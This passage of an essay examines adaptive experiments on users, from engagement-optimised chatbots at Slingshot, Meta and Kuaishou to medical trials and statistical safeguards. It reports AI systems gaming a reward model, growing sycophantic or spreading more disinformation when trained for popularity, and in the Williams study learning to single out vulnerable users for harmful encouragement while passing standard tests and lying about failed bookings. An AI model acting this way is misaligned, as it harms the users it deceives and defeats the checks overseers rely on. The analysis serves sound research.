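Only cycles 5 and 8 were significant on their own. Multiplied together, the measured gains come to 29.4%, but this is too high because of the winner's curse. Zhu and colleagues therefore moved each measured gain $y$ towards the average effect $\mu$ of all 19 prompts they had tested:

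$$\hat\theta=\mu+b\,(y-\mu),\qquad b=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the measured gain and $\tau$ is the estimated spread of the prompts' true effects. A noisier measurement makes $b$ smaller and shrinks the gain more. They estimated $\mu$ at 1.02% and $\tau$ at 1.88%. In the first cycle the standard error was 5%, so $b$ was 0.12 and the gain shrank from 5.91% to about 1.6%.

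The corrected gains multiply to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats $\mu$ as known. Allowing for the standard error of $\mu$, roughly 0.8 percentage points, widens the interval to about 1% to 27%. The prompts probably brought more people back, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

In cycle 4, the sycophancy check led the company to reject a candidate prompt instructing Ash to be brief. The prompt's effect on retention was acceptable, but 13.78% of the answers it produced were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% under the current prompt. Clinicians had approved the prompt before the test, which suggests that reading a prompt is a poor way to predict how a model will behave. The check protected later users, but some users had already received the prompt during the test.

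Among the winning prompts, sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7% over the eight cycles, with no sign of a steady increase, and safety violations never exceeded 0.04% of messages. Selecting for retention doesn't always favour flattery, since one of the two significant gains came from the prompt that put honesty before agreeableness.

### Does coming back mean getting better?

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for using next-day retention instead of a clinical measure. Software records retention automatically, whereas many users never finish a questionnaire. People who use Ash more also show larger improvements in depression. And researchers can measure a long-term clinical effect only if enough users return.

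The practical reason is sound, because small differences in symptoms are as hard to detect as the small effects in the feed experiments, and two days is too short for symptoms to change much.

The clinical evidence is weaker. Zhu and colleagues rely on *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026), but only 298 of those users completed the standard depression questionnaire both at the start and after three weeks. In a larger sample of 23,813, a model estimated the scores. The heaviest users improved by 0.54 standard deviations and early dropouts by 0.13. The study did not assign anyone to use Ash more, so people may have kept using it because they were already improving. Wolfe and colleagues also warn against treating the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement. An earlier pilot, *Generative AI Purpose-built for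 Social and Mental Health* (2025), linked engagement to falling depression scores in two groups, but it defined those groups by their improvement.

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 users for four weeks. On average, life satisfaction, relationships and sleep improved slightly, and people left home a little more often. Grandiosity, a possible sign that a chatbot is feeding users' delusions, did not increase. But the study had no control group, so some users might have improved anyway, and it included only people who were still answering surveys in week 4.

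Even among these users, engagement was only weakly related to improvement. Once the researchers had accounted for where people started, no measure of engagement explained more than 1.2% of the remaining differences in functioning. Each extra day of use was associated with a 0.027-point increase in life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, so someone who used Ash on 20 days would be expected to score about a quarter of a point higher than someone who used it on 10. The number of messages did not predict improvement in functioning. Both studies have co-authors from Slingshot AI, which makes these modest findings more credible.

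All of this evidence compares users rather than prompts, so it can't rule out the surrogate paradox. A person who feels better after one conversation and doesn't return counts as a failure, and one who becomes dependent on Ash counts as a success.

The optimized prompt instructs Ash never to suggest a deeper emotional problem that the user hasn't mentioned, and to stay with practical advice when the user wants it. People may return because Ash respects their wishes, or because it no longer raises subjects they would rather avoid but need to discuss. Next-day retention rises in both cases, so it is hard to judge from retention whether the change helped them. Zhu and colleagues accept that retention is only a convenient proxy and that measuring lasting effects on mental health requires a separate evaluation of the whole system.

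### Meta's social chatbots

Retention is a proxy for recovery in Ash's case, whereas Meta's stated goal was engagement. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta improved the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions and released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

For each version, trained annotators chose the more engaging of two answers. Meta trained a reward model to predict their choices, then trained the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Finally, it compared the new chatbot with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on each.

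Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the chatbots during the week, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they used them. Depth excludes people who didn't use the chatbots, so a version can also raise it by driving away occasional users. But breadth generally rose too, so this is unlikely to explain most of the gains.

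Version 12 failed. On conversations from real users, the reward model preferred its answers to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model and decided to keep this preference rate below 65% in future.

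The A/B test therefore showed that the reward model no longer predicted engagement. Because engagement was the final measure of success, nothing in the process could show that it had stopped reflecting users' interests.

For safety, Meta used automated classifiers to check characters, conversations and new models, and its chatbots rejected unsafe requests and answers. Each new model had to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These measures deal with content that breaks a rule. The main response metrics that Nie and colleagues list cover features such as length, emojis, refusals and preachy language, but not flattery or dependence.

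Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Meta regards both changes as improvements, and many users would probably agree, but a chatbot that flattered people and never challenged them could also score well on both measures.

A company that trains a chatbot on its own conversations can amplify habits that it never chose to reward. In one experiment at Meta, researchers removed all emojis from each answer before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

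### When a language model proposes the next test

At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, a language model now does much of the work of designing experiments. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves product recommendations in short videos. It searches records of past experiments for ideas, proposes a change to the recommender, and uses the A/B results to decide what to try next. People check each proposal for risks to the system, such as technical failures, but don't modify it or judge its benefits.

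The system scores each result with the formula

$$U=\sum_{j}w_j\,\Delta_j-\lambda\sum_{k}w_k\max(0,-\Delta_k).$$

The first sum adds the changes $\Delta_j$ in the core metrics, adjusted for statistical confidence. The second subtracts a penalty for every guardrail metric that gets worse. The weights $w$ set how much each metric counts, and $\lambda$ sets how large the penalty is.

In one series of tests, the system's fifth proposal raised sales by 4.829%, compared with 2.679% for the version human experts had developed. The system took five rounds over eight days, while the experts took ten rounds over 14 days. But the difference in sales is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

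Which proposal ranks first depends on the metric. The second had the largest increase in clicks (1.235%), but all four guardrail metrics fell slightly. The fifth had the smallest increase in clicks (0.370%) and the largest increase in sales. A bandit choosing among the five with clicks as its reward would have favoured the second.

Jiang and colleagues report that the fifth proposal improved every guardrail metric, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. The guardrails covered viewing time and sales and orders elsewhere on the platform. None measured whether buyers were happy with their purchases, and nobody in the process was assigned to ask them.

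### Why new arms add pressure

A bandit can only choose among the arms people give it. At Slingshot, Meta and Kuaishou, each round builds on the previous round's winner, so both real and misleading improvements can accumulate.

Suppose a company tests three new variants of its product in each round and keeps the one with the best metric. Each variant changes the product's true value by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. It also changes the gap between metric and value by a separate random amount with the same standard deviation. The winner then raises the metric by about 1.2 points on average, and half of that is a gain in true value. A bandit with only the first three variants can't improve beyond the best of them. After eight rounds of new variants, the metric has risen by about 9.6 points and the true value by about 4.8.

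So far, the extra search has been good for users. But suppose the company has used up the easy improvements, and new variants differ only in how much they inflate the metric. The metric still rises by about 0.85 points a round, but the product doesn't improve. If the changes that inflate the metric also harm users, as flattery can, the product gets worse every round.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for this effect in models that compete for an audience. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played 20 audience members who chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained each writing model on the winning messages, in some cases together with the audience's comments.

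When the training included comments, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou examined five kinds of harmful content in two models and found that it became more common in nine of the ten cases. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though the posts became more popular.

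Some of the increases were also very small. Misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 products to 13, while the pitches became hardly more persuasive. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so its gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated buyers to real people, at least in this task.

Training can also create an arm that treats different users differently. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's users prefer honest advice, and the other 2% prefer encouragement to do something harmful. The table gives the share of thumbs-up ratings for three versions.

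| Version | The 98% | The 2% | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 50% | 90% | 50.8% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

A bandit choosing between the first two versions would settle on the honest one. Training on ratings can produce the third, a combination nobody proposed. A contextual bandit could find the same combination, but only if people included both kinds of advice as arms and gave it information that distinguished the two groups.

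In simulations by Williams and colleagues, when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from clues about their character and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. The researchers designed the vulnerable users, so we can't infer from the result how often this happens in real products.

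Mixing in conventional safety training did little to prevent the problem, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of making the trip.

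## When is it acceptable to experiment adaptively on people?

Doctors and statisticians have debated for decades whether to change patients' chances of getting each treatment while a trial is running. Their arguments apply only partly to online products, because the best-known medical argument for changing these chances depends on measuring what patients themselves care about.

### The ethical case and its hidden premise

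In a trial that splits patients evenly, half get each treatment until the end, even if one starts to look better. Response-adaptive randomization, the medical term for adaptive allocation, gives later patients a higher chance of getting the treatment that is ahead. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that its supporters most often cite ethical reasons. If early results favour a treatment, fewer patients should get the alternative.

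The argument depends on the measured outcome being the patient's own good, which is a safe assumption if the outcome is survival. If the outcome is a click or a thumbs-up, the argument justifies only giving more people the version they click on or praise.

Suppose an adaptive experiment ends up giving the leading version to 90% of users, and the metric picks the version that is better for them with probability $q$. The expected share of users who get the better version is then

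$$0.9q+0.1(1-q)=0.1+0.8q.$$

With $q=0.9$, 82% of users get the better version, compared with 50% under an even split. With $q=0.5$, adaptive allocation has no advantage, and with $q=0.3$, only 34% of users get the better version. A company that doesn't know whether its metric tracks users' interests therefore can't justify a bandit by appealing to those interests.

### Twelve newborns

In 1985 doctors at the University of Michigan published a trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborns whose lungs were failing. They chose each baby's treatment with a "play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. In its simplest form, the urn starts with one ball for each treatment. The doctors draw a ball, give the treatment it stands for, and put the ball back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies,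 they add one for the other treatment.

After one survival on ECMO and one death on conventional treatment, the urn holds three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, so the next baby has a 75% chance of getting ECMO. In the actual trial, one baby got conventional treatment and died, while 11 got ECMO and survived.

The result convinced few critics, because only one baby had received conventional treatment, and that baby might have been sicker than the rest. If one of the twelve had been bound to die on either treatment, a standard calculation gives a one-in-twelve chance (about 8%) that it would be the baby on conventional treatment, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

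Doctors in Boston therefore ran a second trial, published in 1989. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 28 of 29 babies survived on ECMO and 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. Robertson and colleagues say this trial used fixed randomization, while *Pediatric ECMO Research* calls both trials adaptive. Each description is partly right, because the doctors divided babies evenly between the two treatments until four had died on conventional treatment, then gave ECMO to all the others.

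ECMO did turn out to be better, so the play-the-winner rule had moved babies to the right treatment. A later review of four trials found that 77% of newborns survived with ECMO, compared with 44% without it. If the first trial had split its twelve babies evenly, five more would have received conventional treatment, and at the death rate in the second trial, published in 1989, about two of them would have died. But the first trial's evidence was so weak that doctors ran the second trial, in which ten more babies received conventional treatment and four died. An even split might not have prevented the second trial, since twelve babies are very few under any design.

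### A heart drug that improved the wrong thing

The ECMO trial measured deaths, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen when doctors rely on a surrogate outcome. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. The trial tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats in a preliminary period, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate.

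Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). In April 1989, the trial's independent monitoring board had recommended stopping both drugs.

A bandit rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have moved patients onto the drugs. If it had given the drugs to 95% of the 1,498 patients and the death rate in each group had stayed the same, about 121 patients would have died instead of 89. Only 75 patients would have been on placebo, and two or three of them would have died, so doctors would have had much less evidence that the drugs were dangerous.

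Adaptive trials need results while patients are still enrolling, which creates pressure to use surrogate outcomes. Robertson and colleagues mention a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine that used a quick surrogate response to update the urn that determined treatment assignments. Deaths in the heart trial took months to accumulate, so an adaptive rule based on survival would have been slow to protect patients.

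### The dispute among medical researchers

Response-adaptive randomization is still uncommon. The editorial *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three reviews that used different search criteria and identified 19, 39 and 65 such trials. In the largest review, 71% of the trials lacked a clear report of how the method was implemented. But regulators have accepted trials of this kind as pivotal evidence for approving lemborexant for insomnia and lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease.

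In a 2026 exchange, the statistician Colin Begg called response-adaptive randomization "explicitly unethical". The objection concerns equipoise, the uncertainty among experts that makes it acceptable to choose a patient's treatment at random. Once a trial gives one treatment to 80% of new patients, the question of which is better seems settled, and the other 20% seem to be getting worse care.

Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) reply in *Rejoinder* that equipoise has never required doctors to be split 50–50. They argue that if 40% of experts would prescribe a treatment to their own patients, it can't be wrong for a trial to assign some patients to it. This is a good answer to the claim that unequal odds are unethical in themselves, but it doesn't show that changing the odds is better than keeping them fixed. Sim (2019) points out in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that adaptive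 allocation is only a partial remedy for anyone who thinks growing evidence against a treatment makes it wrong to assign it, since some patients still get that treatment.

Others object that the method often fails to deliver its promised benefit. In a 2020 review, Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of Thompson sampling in trials of up to 200 patients. In some settings, the chance that at least 20 more patients received the worse treatment than the better one was as high as 43%. They caution that other adaptive rules may behave differently. They also find little scope for an adaptive design to beat an even split on every measure with two treatments, but more with several.

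Adaptive allocation is easier to justify when the result will affect few people after the trial, as with a rare disease, where most patients may be in the trial. Suppose treatment B works for 60% of patients and treatment A for 50%, and a trial enrols 200. An even split puts 100 patients on A, which loses 10 successes compared with giving everyone B. An adaptive design that puts only 50 on A loses 5. But suppose the adaptive design also raises the chance of recommending the wrong treatment by five percentage points. With 20,000 later patients, that means another 0.05 × 0.10 × 20,000 = 100 lost successes on average, compared with one if there are only 200 later patients.

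A bandit that runs permanently in an online product resembles a trial for a rare disease, because nearly all users are in the experiment and few come after it. This would be a strong argument for adaptive allocation if the reward measured what is good for users.

### What trials require and product experiments usually don't

Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, count a change as part of an adaptive design only if the protocol specifies it in advance, not if researchers improvise it. A bandit's update rule meets this condition as long as nobody changes the reward or the arms midway. Product experiments otherwise offer much less protection than clinical trials do.

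| Protection | Confirmatory clinical trial | Typical product experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Participants agree after researchers explain the risks | Users often don't know they are in a test |
| Rules fixed in advance | A protocol sets the permitted changes and the final analysis | The company can change its plan |
| Independent monitoring | A committee outside the research team reviews safety data | Employees or software review the results |
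| Stopping for harm | The protocol or the committee can end the trial early | The company may set guardrail metrics |

In *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) report that companies sometimes review their experiments internally but rarely submit them to an ethics review. They don't claim that every test needs an ethics review, and few people would ask for one for a minor change such as the colour of a button.

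Medical trials don't always meet medicine's own standards either. Baas and colleagues cite an older review in which only 576 of 1,772 randomized trials in leading journals reported using a monitoring committee or interim analyses. In the 1989 ECMO trial, doctors asked for consent only from parents whose babies they had assigned to ECMO.

Consent is also harder to obtain for an adaptive trial. If doctors tell a new patient that she has an 80% chance of getting treatment B, they reveal that B is ahead, but if they don't, she may not understand what she is agreeing to. Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, adds that doctors shouldn't suggest that patients are more likely to benefit directly because the trial is adaptive. A company that tells users its experiment "learns what works best for you" would be making a similar promise.

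### How a toothbrushing trial supervised its algorithm

Some digital-health researchers have applied these protections to a bandit that kept learning while people used it. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. A university ethics board approved the protocol and the consent procedure, and the team registered the trial publicly.

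Twice a day, a form of Thompson sampling decided whether to send each person a prompt. It learned from everyone's data and updated once a week. Its reward was

$$R=Q-C,$$

where $Q$ was the quality of the person's brushing, measured by sensors in the toothbrush, and $C$ was a penalty for prompting someone who had recently received many prompts. A lower threshold applied to people who were already brushing well. The penalty stood for the risk that people would tire of the messages and ignore later ones. The team also kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1, so that it would always collect data on both options.

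Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain what the system did when something went wrong:

- If the app couldn't get a new schedule of prompts, it followed the last one. Each schedule covered 70 days.
- If the system couldn't use the algorithm to build a schedule, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent.
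- If data were missing or corrupted, the system stored them but didn't let the algorithm learn from them.

The software also sorted problems by severity. Red meant a threat to participants or to the scientific value of the data, such as far too many or too few prompts, and triggered an immediate email to the engineers. Yellow meant the algorithm might not learn properly, and green meant the team had to record the problem for the final analysis. Clinic staff checked the number of prompts every day.

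The team needed all three fallback rules. The algorithm's server failed for two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024, affecting 23 and 24 people respectively. Their apps kept using their old schedules. A different part of the system once sent some participants blank schedules, and staff noticed the problem on their dashboard. Despite these precautions, an engineering fault made the data from 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

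The fallback rules protect people from software failures, but they can't detect when working software is optimizing the wrong thing. Oralytics reduced that risk by rewarding good brushing and penalizing excessive prompts, though brushing is still a proxy for healthy teeth.

The team also checked whether the algorithm had really learned anything by rerunning the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in a given situation. For people who brushed badly in the morning, had received several prompts and hadn't opened the app, the apparent benefit of prompting was probably due to chance. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) also recommends simulations before launch, using data from earlier studies to test candidate algorithms without risk to anyone.

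In the Oralytics toothbrushing trial, the worst likely result of a bad decision was an annoying message or a missed reminder. A chatbot that gives medical or mental health advice can do far more harm, so the trial's modest risks don't justify giving the chatbot's users less protection.

### What the law requires

Few legal duties apply specifically to experiments on users. In the United States, the Common Rule (45 CFR Part 46) requires ethics review and usually informed consent, but mainly for research that federal agencies conduct or fund. It also defines research as work "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which may exclude a company's test of its own product. Maryland applies the Common Rule to research on people regardless of who funds it, but the same definition may exclude product tests there too. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for clinical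 investigations of drugs and medical devices.

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to more companies, but it regulates platforms' risks rather than individual experiments. Under Article 34, very large platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, at least once a year and before releasing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A major change to a feed could require such an assessment, but the article doesn't require consent or independent committee review for each test. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data, but consent is only one of the six it allows.

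The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also has a consent rule for real-world tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, but normally not ordinary chatbots. None of these laws imposes a general duty to ask users before assigning them to different versions of a product.

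### Who bears the cost of exploration?

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) examined the ethics of systems that experiment on people autonomously, including in transport and healthcare. They proposed judging these systems by whether they respect users' autonomy, minimize risk and distribute it fairly.

Exploration always places a burden on someone. If a navigation app has no data on how fast a new road is, it has to send some drivers there to find out. Those drivers may arrive late so that later drivers get better directions. This seems acceptable if everyone takes a turn, but a bandit's objective doesn't require it to share the burden equally.

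Suppose a contextual bandit has to try an unfamiliar version on 1,000 people in each language to estimate how well it works. If a million users speak English and 10,000 speak Icelandic, 0.1% of the English speakers and 10% of the Icelandic speakers receive the version in the trial, so an Icelandic speaker is 100 times as likely to get a version that may be bad. But if the company tests only in English, Icelandic speakers may later get a version that doesn't suit them.

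Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, propose choosing the test with the highest value of

$$E(\text{information})-\sum_j w_j\,E(\text{harm}_j)-E(\text{cost}),$$

where each weight $w_j$ reflects the importance of one kind of harm. They warn that expected values can hide who gets hurt. A test that exposes 10,000 people to a 0.1% risk has the same expected harm as one that exposes 100 people to a 10% risk. Leaving groups out of tests isn't a solution either. Of 130 AI medical devices approved in the United States, 93 had no assessment at more than one site, so doctors may not know how well they work for patients elsewhere.

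Autonomous systems also make it less clear who is responsible. With a bandit, no employee decides that a particular user should get the harmful version, but employees choose the arms, the reward and the stopping conditions, and can answer for those choices. When an AI system proposes the arms too, as at Kuaishou, employees make fewer of these choices. A company could make responsibility clearer by requiring a named person to approve the reward, the limits on what the system may try, and a plan for detecting harm.

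### Is an untested launch worse?

Companies can reply that they have to release new versions somehow, and that launching without a test exposes everyone to an untested version. Refusing to experiment can also leave people with a worse product or treatment.

The reply that tests expose fewer people works well for a small test, but a company can't use it to defend a bandit that quickly gives the new version to nearly everyone. In the earlier example of an AI assistant, launching the more harmful version for everyone would have caused 140 extra cases of harm in two weeks. The 5% test would have caused 7, and the bandit 135.

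The comparison with a full launch also assumes that the company would otherwise have launched. Compared with keeping the old version, the 5% test causes seven extra cases of harm. The test may still be worth running if the new version could plausibly have been better and the company uses the results to decide whether to launch. If the new version had instead prevented one case of harm in 10,000, ten more people would have been harmed each day without it.

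The reply fails when nobody intends to launch the worse version, as in Microsoft's 2011 test of deliberately inferior Bing results. The test produced useful knowledge, but Microsoft couldn't claim to be protecting other users from an untested launch. It needed a different justification, such as that the harm was small and the findings would improve the search engine.

A bandit that chooses headlines or page layouts is usually acceptable without individual consent, because a bad choice does readers little harm and they can easily leave. A chatbot for people in distress needs more safeguards if it is rewarded when users return the next day, because users may not recognize the harm and the harm may increase the reward. Statistical rules can slow the chatbot's release, but the company should also ask for users' consent, measure the harm directly and give someone independent the power to stop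 the experiment.

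## Which safeguards limit the harm, and what do they miss?

Statistical safeguards can settle how many people may receive a new version and how much evidence should stop it. Consent and independent oversight don't settle either question. But many statistical safeguards track only the interim metric, so they protect users only from harm that the metric records.

### Traffic floors and exposure caps

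The simplest safeguard for a bandit is a floor, a minimum share of traffic for every arm. In the worked example, version B of the AI assistant gets better ratings than version A but seriously harms one more user in 10,000. Suppose the company guarantees A 10% of users after day 1. A then has 180,000 users after 14 days instead of 50,000, which makes the harm data much more informative, but B still gets 90% of the traffic.

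A cap does the opposite and limits the new version to a small share until the company has assessed the harm.

| Design | Days | Users on B | Extra people harmed | Expected z for harm | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 14 | 1,350,000 | 135 | 1.5 | 34% |
| Thompson sampling, at least 10% on A after day 1 | 14 | 1,220,000 | 122 | 2.7 | 77% |
| B capped at 5% | 14 | 70,000 | 7 | 1.5 | 32% |
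| B capped at 5% | 46 | 230,000 | 23 | 2.7 | 78% |

The floor improves the evidence a lot but prevents only 13 cases of harm. The cap produces equally good evidence with 23 extra cases instead of 122, but takes 46 days instead of 14.

That delay exposes more people to harm if B is the safer version. With the harm rates swapped, the bandit with a floor would spare 122 people from harm in two weeks, and the cap would spare only 7. A cap therefore makes most sense when a new version could do serious harm and the old one is tolerable. The cap also depends on the company checking for harm. If managers lift the cap after two weeks because the ratings are good, there is a 68% chance that the harm data show nothing significant.

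### Automated phased release

A 5% cap is arbitrary. The phased release that Li and colleagues automated instead calculates how many users can safely receive the new version at each stage. Given a budget $B$ for losses (a negative number) and a tolerance $\delta$ for exceeding it, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It gives each stage part of the tolerance. If $\delta$ is 5% and there are ten equal stages, each may have a $1-0.95^{1/10}\approx0.51\%$ chance of exhausting the budget.
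2. It updates its estimate of each version's average outcome. If the estimate starts with mean $m_0$ and variance $v_0$, and $n$ users then produce a total outcome $S$ with variance $\sigma^2$ per user, the posterior (the updated probability distribution) is normal with

$$\text{mean}=\frac{m_0/v_0+S/\sigma^2}{1/v_0+n/\sigma^2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1/v_0+n/\sigma^2}.$$

3. It predicts the total effect of the release so far if $m$ more users get the new version. If $M$ users already have it and their outcomes add up to $S_1$, the predicted effect is

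$$\mu(m)=S_1+m\,\hat\mu_1-(M+m)\,\hat\mu_0,$$

where $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the posterior means for the new and old versions. The last term estimates what all these users would have produced with the old version.

4. It chooses the largest $m$, up to half of the stage's users, for which

$$\mu(m)-q\,\sigma(m)\ge B.$$

Here $\sigma(m)$ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and $q$ is 2.57 for a 0.51% chance. If no $m$ satisfies the condition, nobody gets the new version at that stage.

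In one simulation, each stage has 500 users, the budget is a loss of 500 units and the algorithm starts with almost no knowledge of either version. The formula allows only 13 users to receive the new version at the first stage. If that version proves one unit better per user, the number rises to 250, the maximum, at the next stage. If it proves one unit worse, 139 users still receive it at the next stage, because some of the budget remains. The algorithm has no rule for withdrawing a version that is clearly worse but still within the budget, so people have to make that decision.

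Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of several kinds of data. The budget ran out in only about 1.2% of releases, although the tolerance allowed 5%. This held for normally distributed outcomes, yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes with occasional extreme values. The algorithm is therefore somewhat more cautious than it needs to be, which slows releases.

The control failed when the new version's effect worsened from stage to stage, because the algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones. The control can therefore fail when harm builds up slowly, even if the budget is based on the right outcome.

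They also simulated users based on summary figures from a six-stage release at LinkedIn. When the algorithm held back part of the budget for later stages, its schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's staff had chosen by judgment. A version of Thompson sampling did worse, either starting too aggressively or expanding too slowly, depending on one setting.

None of this helps if the budget counts only the interim metric. Suppose the assistant's company releases version B in daily stages, with a budget of 1,000 lost thumbs-ups and a 5% tolerance, and expects each version to get a thumbs-up from about 60% of users, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The algorithm gives B to about 5,200 users on day 1. B gets better ratings than A, so the release uses none of the budget, and B will probably go to half of all users from day 2, the fastest increase the rules allow. After 14 days,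 the release has harmed about 66 extra people.

The 50% limit at least keeps many users on A, so anyone who tested for harm would find strong evidence of it (z about 3.7).

The company could count harm in the budget instead. Li and colleagues describe an extension in which the budget can combine several metrics, for instance by counting the worst effect among them. This extension requires more computation and generally leads to slower releases. With a budget of 20 extra cases of harm, B could reach at most about 200,000 users on average. But the algorithm can count only harms that the company learns about before the next stage. Its approximations are also less reliable when a stage with 5,200 users on B produces only one or two cases.

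### Bandits that stay close to a baseline

A company may also worry that a bandit will lose too much revenue while it tries unfamiliar versions. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require the total expected reward to stay above a fixed share of what the existing version would have earned, at every point in the experiment:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

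Here $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the arm that user $s$ received, $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the existing version, and $\alpha$ is the share the company is willing to lose.

At each step, the algorithm identifies the arm with the highest plausible reward. It then checks whether the constraint would still hold if every arm's true average were at the low end of its confidence interval. If not, it uses the existing version.

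With A as the existing version and $\alpha=10\%$, the bandit has to average at least 0.54 thumbs-ups per user. Each user on A adds 0.06 to the surplus above that minimum, and trying an untested version, which might earn nothing, could use up 0.54. The bandit therefore has to assign nine users to A before it can try B once. As it learns more about B, it can explore faster.

For $K$ alternative arms and $n$ users, the regret is at most of the order

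$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows very slowly with $n$. The second term is the price of the constraint, and halving $\alpha$ doubles it. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a cost of this kind. In their simulations with $\alpha=10\%$, the conservative bandit eventually did almost as well as an unconstrained one.

The constraint protects only the reward. Once the bandit has estimated B's ratings, each user on B adds 0.08 to the surplus, compared with 0.06 for each user on A, so B counts as safer under the constraint even though it is more harmful.

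### Guardrails inside a bandit

Spotify objects that ordinary bandits have no guardrails, but a company can add a guardrail metric to the algorithm. Daulton, Singh and colleagues did this at Facebook in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019). For each choice, their algorithm draws a plausible reward and guardrail value for every arm. It rules out arms whose drawn guardrail value is too far below the baseline's, then picks the arm with the highest drawn reward from the rest.

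Thompson sampling with a guardrail was tested on video uploads. Higher quality makes files larger, so more uploads fail and more users lose patience and cancel. Every version of ordinary Thompson sampling in the test made uploads less reliable. With the guardrail, many versions improved both quality and reliability.

The guardrail applied to each upload's circumstances, such as the device and connection, not just to the average. An average can hide a group that is worse off. In a separate simulation, an algorithm that enforced the guardrail only on the running total broke it on more than 40% of individual choices when the tolerance was loose. But a guardrail that compares each group's results with those under the existing version preserves any unfairness that version already has.

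In the assistant example, suppose the guardrail requires B's drawn harm rate to be no higher than A's, and the company learns of every case the same day. If the first day brings the expected 10 cases on A and 15 on B, B passes about 16% of the time, so it gets about 16% of users on the second day instead of nearly all of them. But about one time in six, B looks no more harmful than A on the first day by chance, and it then gets at least half of users.

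The definition of the guardrail is just as important. If a company required that the share of unharmed users fall by no more than 1%, it would allow about 102 cases of harm per 10,000 users, or 51 times as many as with A.

### Why rare harms pass the usual tests

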